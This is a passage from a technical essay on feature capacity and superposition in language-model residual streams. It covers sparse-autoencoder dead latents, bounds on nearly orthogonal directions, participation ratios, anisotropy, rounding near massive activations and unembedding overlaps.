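The rows of $W_D$ are the latents' random starting directions, and the columns of *V* are the top 768 of 4,096 components. On average, a random direction has only 19% of its squared length in the subspace spanned by those 768 components. After this step, it lies entirely in that subspace.

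The number of dead latents fell from about 16,000 to 4 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 50 active at a time, for layer 15's attention output. The share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million, but only when the method was combined with a different optimizer, SparseAdam, which updates a latent only on steps where it is active. Starting the latents in a random subspace made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters. The method made little difference on the residual stream, where few latents are usually dead.

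Reviving dead latents nearly doubled the number of active latents in the smaller dictionary but reduced the reconstruction error by only 5%.

### What a count of latents can tell us

The number of active latents depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries of 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents on GPT-2, of which about 1,530, 2,860 and 4,850, respectively, were active. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing one direction out of 3,584 raised the number of active latents from 5,098 to 7,638, although the model hadn't changed.

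Combining several runs doesn't give a reliable count of features either. If 30% of latents recur, two runs with 131,000 latents each would yield about 223,000 distinct latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that even latents that don't recur individually lie in subspaces that do. Different runs seem to divide the same subspace along different axes, so the extra latents may not be extra features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

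Latents that recur across runs are stronger evidence, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7. In GPT-2, about 1,380 latents from one run have a match in another, which is 1.8 times the stream's width, even though one direction holds 97% of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, about 2,400 latents recur with the standard method and about 4,700 with PC1 removed. An outlier can therefore make a model seem to have fewer features than dimensions.

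These numbers are still not estimates of capacity. Some of the recurring latents may be near-duplicates, and the directions that reconstruct activations well are not necessarily the ones that later blocks use. The true number of features could also be much higher, since the Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary had only 14,336 latents and left 22% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained after the correction.

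## Does an uneven spread of variance reduce the number of features that fit?

An uneven spread of variance doesn't by itself reduce the number of features that fit in the residual stream. Even if one direction holds 97% of the variance, later blocks can read features along all the others. The model loses room only along directions it never writes to or where the signal is too weak to distinguish from noise. The usual formulas for the number of features depend on the stream's width, and replacing the width with an effective dimensionality is valid only under assumptions that trained models may not meet.

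### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit?

Suppose that any two feature directions may have a cosine similarity of at most *ε* in size. The simplest way to find many such directions is to draw them at random. As an appendix to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives, the cosine similarity of two random directions has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. The chance that it exceeds *ε* in size is at most about $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since *N* directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, we expect less than one pair over the limit as long as

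$$N < e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves a bound of this form for vectors whose coordinates have random signs.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) applies a similar bound to Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, with *ε* = 0.0645. For these values, the formula above guarantees only 71 directions, although the coordinate axes alone provide 4,096. Guha uses a more cautious constant, 8 instead of 4, which reduces the number of directions to 8. Fitting the constant to simulated random vectors gives a value of 3.03, which raises the number to 277.

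The random bound is so low because it requires every pair to stay within the limit, even though only about one random pair in 27,000 exceeds it. One can instead draw directions one at a time and reject any that overlap too much with an earlier one. Each accepted direction rules out about 1/27,000 of all possible directions, so there is room for another until about 27,000 are in place.

Guha went further and used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors apart, in spaces with 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The following formula fits the results with an average error of 8%:

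$$N \le d\, e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.293}$$

The table applies this formula, and a version with four fitted constants, to Llama 2 7B's *ε*. The lower rows show the results if the model could use only part of its width.

| Usable width | Dimensions | Directions, one constant | Directions, four constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,096 | 2.2 billion | 40 million |
| 90% | 3,686 | 520 million | 19 million |
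| 50% | 2,048 | 1.5 million | 560,000 |
| 10% | 410 | 1,500 | 2,200 |

By the first formula, losing a tenth of the width would leave hundreds of millions of directions, while losing nine-tenths would leave fewer than two thousand. Whether anisotropy matters therefore seems to depend on which effective dimensionality one uses.

#### Why the counts are fragile

The two formulas fit the simulations about equally well, but their predictions at full width differ by a factor of 54. The largest simulated set had 32,000 vectors, so both predictions are extrapolations far beyond the simulated data.

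Neither formula is a true upper limit. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) describes sets of *d*/2 + 1 orthonormal bases in which any two vectors from different bases have a cosine similarity of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. For a width of 4,096, these bases contain 8.4 million directions with cosine similarities of 0 or ±1/64. With *ε* = 1/64, Guha's one-constant formula gives only about 8,900, so gradient descent evidently does not find the best arrangements.

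The value of *ε* is even less certain. Guha sets it to the mean cosine similarity between token embeddings plus two standard deviations, assuming that a model tolerates the same overlap between features. But some pairs of embeddings exceed this value by construction, so the 32,000 embeddings of Llama 2 7B don't support Guha's claim that training packs directions more tightly than chance. The same rule would give random vectors an *ε* of 0.031, less than half the model's.

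Small changes in *ε* greatly change the number of directions because *ε* is squared in an exponent. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but the four-constant formula gives 8 quadrillion directions for Llama 2 70B, where *ε* is 0.0996, and 44 million for Llama 3.1 70B, where *ε* is 0.0441.

Anisotropy can even raise the estimate. If all embeddings share a direction, their cosine similarities rise, and so does *ε*. By the formula, a model with a width of 2,048 and an *ε* of 0.25 would have room for 2 × 10²⁰ directions. Guha calls such results vacuous and excludes models with *ε* above 0.2, including both GPT-OSS models and most of the small Gemma and Qwen models. For the rest, Guha recommends the formula mainly for comparing models, since it describes what is geometrically possible, not how many features a model has learned.

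### When can an effective dimensionality replace the width?

The substitution is exact if all the feature directions lie in a subspace with *D* dimensions. The formulas then apply with *D* in place of *d*, and a low *D* would be a severe limit. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, states that among *N* unit vectors in *D* dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of at least

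$$\sqrt{\frac{N - D}{D\,(N - 1)}}$$

in size. With *D* = 41, or 1% of Llama 2 7B's width, and the same *ε*, at most 49 directions fit.

A participation ratio of 41 is a much weaker statement, because the remaining directions may hold little variance but still be in use. To find out when the ratio determines the overlap between features, let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be feature directions of length 1 and define

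$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$$

The eigenvalues of *M* add up to 1 and describe how evenly the feature directions cover the space. The average squared cosine similarity over all pairs, counting each direction's pair with itself, is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \text{tr}(M^2) = \frac{1}{\text{PR}(M)}$$

If the directions cover the space evenly, the participation ratio is *d* and the mean squared overlap is 1/*d*, the same as for random directions. If the participation ratio is 10, the typical overlap is about 0.3, and interference is severe.

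However, researchers measure the covariance of the activations, not *M*. If the features vary independently and feature *i* has variance $s_i$, the two are related by

$$C = \sum_i s_i\, w_i w_i^\top$$

When all the variances are equal, *C* is just a multiple of *M*, and both have the same participation ratio. The substitution also works, approximately, if the feature directions are random draws from a distribution with covariance *C*. The average squared dot product of two such draws is $\text{tr}(C^2)$ and their average squared length is $\text{tr}(C)$, so

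$$\frac{\text{tr}(C^2)}{\text{tr}(C)^2} = \frac{1}{\text{PR}(C)}$$

The reciprocal of the participation ratio (1/PR) is close to the mean squared cosine similarity if PR is large, because the draws then have similar lengths. In the earlier example with 97% of the variance on one direction, 1/PR is 0.94 but the mean squared cosine similarity is about 0.65.

Both versions assume that the model's features are spread in the same way as its variance, but a single strong feature can make this assumption false. Suppose a residual stream of width 4,096 has a million features, each with variance 1, spread evenly over all directions. The activations then have a participation ratio of 4,096. If we add one feature with a variance of 32 million, it accounts for 97% of the total variance and the ratio drops to 1.06. The original million features still have a mean squared cosine similarity of 1/4,096 with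 each other. Massive activations resemble this case, since they add nearly the same enormous vector to a few tokens.

Even without outliers, the choice of dimensionality measure affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The simple spectrum that resembled Llama-3.1-8B's had a participation ratio of 316, while the model's measured effective rank was 3,611. With *ε* = 0.0645, Guha's one-constant formula gives 870 directions for the participation ratio and 400 million for the effective rank.

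#### Sharing out the dimensions

A different measure from work on toy networks gives each feature a fraction of a dimension:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here the vectors can have any length. A feature has $D_i = 1$ if its vector is perpendicular to all the others, and $D_i = 2/3$ if it is one of three equally long vectors at 120° in a plane. As Shi and colleagues explain, the $D_i$ values can't add up to more than the rank of the matrix of feature vectors. The rank is the number of dimensions the vectors span, however short the vectors are. If 4,096 features have perpendicular vectors, one of length 1,000 and the rest of length 1, their $D_i$ values add up to 4,096. If those features also have equal variance, the participation ratio of the activations is only about 1.

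*Spectral Superposition* (2026) tested whether training fills the available dimensions. In 3,200 runs, small networks compressed 1,024 features into 16 to 512 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The fractions of a dimension that the features occupied added up to approximately the full width. The networks were far simpler than transformers, but the result shows that training for reconstruction alone is enough to make a network use nearly all its dimensions.

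### Writing along one direction, reading along another

Representation vectors don't strictly need a small average overlap with each other either. Interference depends on $v_i \cdot w_j$, not on $w_i \cdot w_j$, so each representation vector has to be nearly orthogonal only to the probes of other features. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish representing a feature linearly from being able to read it linearly.

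For example, the representation vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The probes $v_1 = (1, -4/3)$ and $v_2 = (0, 5/3)$ still read them perfectly:

$$v_1 \cdot w_1 = 1, \quad v_1 \cdot w_2 = 0, \quad v_2 \cdot w_1 = 0, \quad v_2 \cdot w_2 = 1$$

The cost is that both probes have length 5/3 instead of 1, so they amplify any noise in the stream by the same factor.

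Exact readings like these are possible only for up to *d* features. Garg and colleagues prove that strongly aligned directions are compatible with superposition too. They start with many nearly orthogonal vectors $c_i$, add a multiple of one extra vector $a$ to obtain the representation vectors, and add a multiple of another, $b$, to obtain the probes:

$$w_i = c_i + \lambda a, \qquad v_i = c_i + \lambda b$$

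With *λ* = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. A feature's own probe and representation vector have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet if *a* and *b* are perpendicular to each other and to all the $c_i$, then

$$v_i \cdot w_j = c_i \cdot c_j$$

so the interference is the same as without the added vectors. The arrangement uses up two dimensions, one for *a* and one for *b*. Garg and colleagues need more than two in their proof because they let *a* and *b* overlap slightly with the other vectors.

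A model built this way would look extremely anisotropic. If two tokens each have ten active features with value 1 and share none, both vectors contain 30*a* plus a part of length about $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine similarity is 900/910, or 0.99. Trained models could therefore have a narrow cone and still fit almost the full number of features, although nothing shows that their cone arises this way.

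The lengths of the vectors limit how far such arrangements can go. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation vector or probe is longer than *γ*, and every reading is accurate to within *e*, then two representation vectors can have a cosine similarity of at most

$$\frac{e\,\gamma^2}{1 - e} + \sqrt{1 - \frac{(1 - e)^2}{\gamma^4}}$$

For *γ* = 1 and *e* = 0.01, the limit is 0.15. If readings are perfectly accurate, vectors of length 1 must be orthogonal and each probe must equal its representation vector. With *γ*² = 10, which the example with *λ* = 3 needs, the limit is above 0.99 for accurate readings. Transformers have no fixed cap on these lengths, but long probes amplify noise.

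### How many features can be active at once?

The width limits the number of simultaneously active features much more tightly than the total number. Suppose that at most *k* of *N* features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and that a fixed set of linear probes must read every such combination accurately. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to $k^2 \log N$ is enough, and that the width must be at least proportional to

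$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{N}{k}$$

if *k* isn't too large compared with *N*. The first result uses nearly orthogonal directions. If no two overlap by more than *e*/*k*, then *k* active features can't add more than *e* to any reading. The second result holds for any choice of representation vectors and probes. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't improve how the width grows with *k*. More complicated decoders, which search for the sparsest explanation of an activation, need a width of only about $k \log(N/k)$.

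A reading must be accurate to within 1/2 to tell whether a feature is 0 or 1. For a width of 4,096, the random bound then guarantees $e^{256/k^2}$ features when $k$ are active at once. That is 8.9 million features for $k = 4$, 28,000 for $k = 5$ and 55 for $k = 8$. The figure for $k = 8$ is far below the 4,096 features that orthogonal directions allow.

These guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the active features interfere in the same direction. Usually, some of the interference cancels. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size as about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for random directions. With $k = 64$ active features and a width of $d = 4{,}096$, that is 0.125. A threshold of 1/2 is then four standard deviations from zero, so a probe would mistake about one inactive feature in 32,000 for an active one.

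Later blocks also have to compute with the features. Li and colleagues calculate the width that one layer needs to determine, for every pair of features, whether both are active. If each answer may use the best common threshold and all answers must be correct with high probability, the width is about

$$d \approx k\left(3\sqrt{2\log k} + \sqrt{2\log(N-k)}\right)^2$$

For a width of 4,096 and a million features, this allows about 24 to be active at once. The strictest of their four criteria allows about 15. Increasing the number of features to a billion would lower the 24 only to 21, but halving the width would lower it to 13. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large *k*, so these figures are rough. They suggest that a real loss of width would make it harder to use many features together long before the model ran out of directions.

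### Stretching the stream

The participation ratio can't by itself measure capacity, because one can change it almost at will without changing what the probes read. In Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, the starting point is that a network's output stays the same if one multiplies its activations by an invertible matrix *S* and the weights that read them by the inverse. In terms of features, each representation vector becomes $Sw$ and each probe becomes $S^{-\top}v$, so

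$$(S^{-\top} v) \cdot (S w) = v^\top S^{-1} S\, w = v \cdot w$$

Every signal and every bit of cross-talk stays the same. The covariance, however, changes from *C* to $SCS^\top$.

If *S* stretches one direction of an isotropic stream of width 4,096 by a factor of 364, that direction then holds 97% of the variance, and the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 1.06. For features in random directions, the mean squared cosine similarity rises from 1/4,096 to about 0.65. But the probes shrink by the same factor along the stretched direction, so the model can read exactly as many features as before. Whitening could make the stream isotropic again, but it wouldn't add any capacity.

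Rotations, which earlier explained why outliers needn't lie on coordinate axes, are a special case that preserves all lengths and angles. Stretching preserves neither.

Cain tested the effect on two small networks that classify images. Stretching the activations and correcting the weights to match left the predictions identical, but it changed the cosine similarities between activations by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in a convolutional network. In both, about eight of each vector's ten nearest neighbors stayed the same.

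A transformer doesn't quite have this freedom, because stretching changes the length of the vector, and the normalization layers divide by that length. This scales all the readings on a token by a common factor, which changes how strongly a block responds but not which features it can distinguish.

### What does limit capacity?

A stretch can be inverted only if it doesn't flatten any direction completely. If the model never writes along a direction, no adjustment of the probes can recover a feature there, and the usable width drops by one.

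This limit depends on rank, not variance, which is clearest when features are always active. Shi and colleagues show that if *N* features vary independently with variance 1 and the stream spans *d* dimensions, linear probes must leave at least *N* − *d* of the total variance unexplained. With 8,192 such features and a stream that spans its full width of 4,096, this minimum is half of the total variance. If the stream spanned only 410 dimensions, it would be 95%. These limits hold for any lengths and angles of the feature vectors.

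The other limit is noise. If the stream also contains an error $\xi$, the reading of a probe $v$ includes the extra term $v \cdot \xi$. Stretching leaves readings unchanged only if there is no noise or the noise stretches with the features. If a direction shrinks by a factor of 1,000 but the noise stays the same, the probe has to be 1,000 times as long, and it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

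Suppose the overall standard deviation is 1,000 in the spectrum with 97% of the variance on one direction. Each of the other 4,095 directions then has a standard deviation of 2.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would barely affect them, but noise with a standard deviation of 10 would obscure them all. The participation ratio of the signal is 1.06 at either noise level. Finding the usable width requires comparing the variance along each direction with the noise there, not with the variance along PC1.

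Interference from a very strong feature also acts like noise. In a stream of width 4,096, a feature with the value 3,000 adds about 3,000/64 = 47 to the reading of a random probe. Removing the probe's component along the strong feature's direction eliminates this interference, and that component holds on average 1/4,096 of the probe's squared length. Each strong feature removed this way uses up one dimension. Guha's one-constant formula implies that losing one dimension out of 4,096 reduces the number of directions that fit by 0.35%.

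#### Rounding next to a massive activation

Rounding adds noise that we can calculate. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. It is 1/128 between 1 and 2, and 16 between 2,048 and 4,096.

Suppose a coordinate holds 3,008 on a token with massive activations, and a block adds 5 to it. The sum, 3,013, rounds back to 3,008, so the stored value doesn't change. If another coordinate of the same token holds 1, adding 0.05 raises its stored value by 0.047.

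A feature that is spread over many coordinates is barely affected. A feature of strength 20 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each one by 20/64 = 0.31. The massive coordinate loses this change completely, while the others keep it to within 0.004 if their values are below 2. A probe that ignores the massive coordinate reads 19.995 instead of 20. Only a feature that lies mostly along that coordinate is at risk, and only on the few tokens with massive activations.

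Spreading the same large value over the whole vector would reduce precision more. Each coordinate would then hold about 47, where representable numbers are 0.25 apart, and rounding noise in every direction would be 32 times as large as it is for values between 1 and 2. Keeping outliers in single coordinates therefore preserves precision in the rest of the stream, although the rotation test described earlier suggests that the benefit is small in practice.

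Shi and colleagues give a simple limit on how much information finite precision allows. If each coordinate lies between −*R* and *R* and the smallest distinguishable step is *δ*, the vector can hold at most

$$d \log_2\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right)$$

bits. A coordinate that ranges from −2 to 2 in steps of 1/128 contributes 9.0 bits. One that ranges from −3,000 to 3,000 in steps of 16 contributes 8.6. A massive coordinate could therefore hold almost as much information as an ordinary one, if the model varied it by large enough amounts. Losing it entirely would cost about 0.02% of the total.

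### Overlaps in trained models

Guda measured the participation ratio in eight base models and found no systematic growth with width. The ratio was 2.9 to 7.2 for the second of the four parts into which Guda divides activations, and only 33 to 65 for the large remainder, which spans thousands of dimensions. Guda concludes that extra width gives a model more room but not more effective dimensions. If the participation ratio determined how closely features crowd together, wider models would need higher ratios to reduce interference.

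Measurements of the unembedding matrix suggest that models use the extra room. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the matrix's rows in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with up to 72 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine similarity fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as it would for random directions. The data are noisy, and the researchers didn't fit a line to them. But a participation ratio of 65 would imply a mean squared cosine similarity of 0.015 at any width, while 1/width is 0.00012 for a width of 8,192. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 are also the families in which one direction holds most of the middle-layer variance.

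The rule predicts the trend better than the actual values. Guha reports an *ε* of 0.36 for the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses the same matrix for its unembedding. If the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.36, the mean squared cosine similarity is at least 0.36²/5 = 0.026, which is 23 times 1/width for this model. A shared direction probably explains much of the excess, because the average cosine similarity is far from zero in models with such a high *ε*. This shared direction is harmless at the output because it adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

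Liu and colleagues also trained toy networks with many more features than dimensions. When nearly all features were represented, up to about *d*²/2 of the most frequent ones spread out almost as evenly as the Welch bound allows. For a width of 4,096, that would be 8.4 million features, about the same as in the construction from 2008. The remaining features overlapped much more. The loss of these networks fell in proportion to 1/width unless a few features were much more common than the rest.

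In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as width to the power of −0.91, close to the −1 predicted from the toy networks. This fits the idea that wider models have less interference, but it is weaker evidence than the overlaps because wider models are usually deeper too, and depth lowers the loss in other ways.

The rows of the unembedding matrix are probes for the last layer, so the overlaps between them may differ from those between representation vectors in the middle layers, where the variance is most uneven. Guha says that testing near-orthogonality in the middle layers would be the most direct way to check the assumption that embeddings and features tolerate the same overlap.
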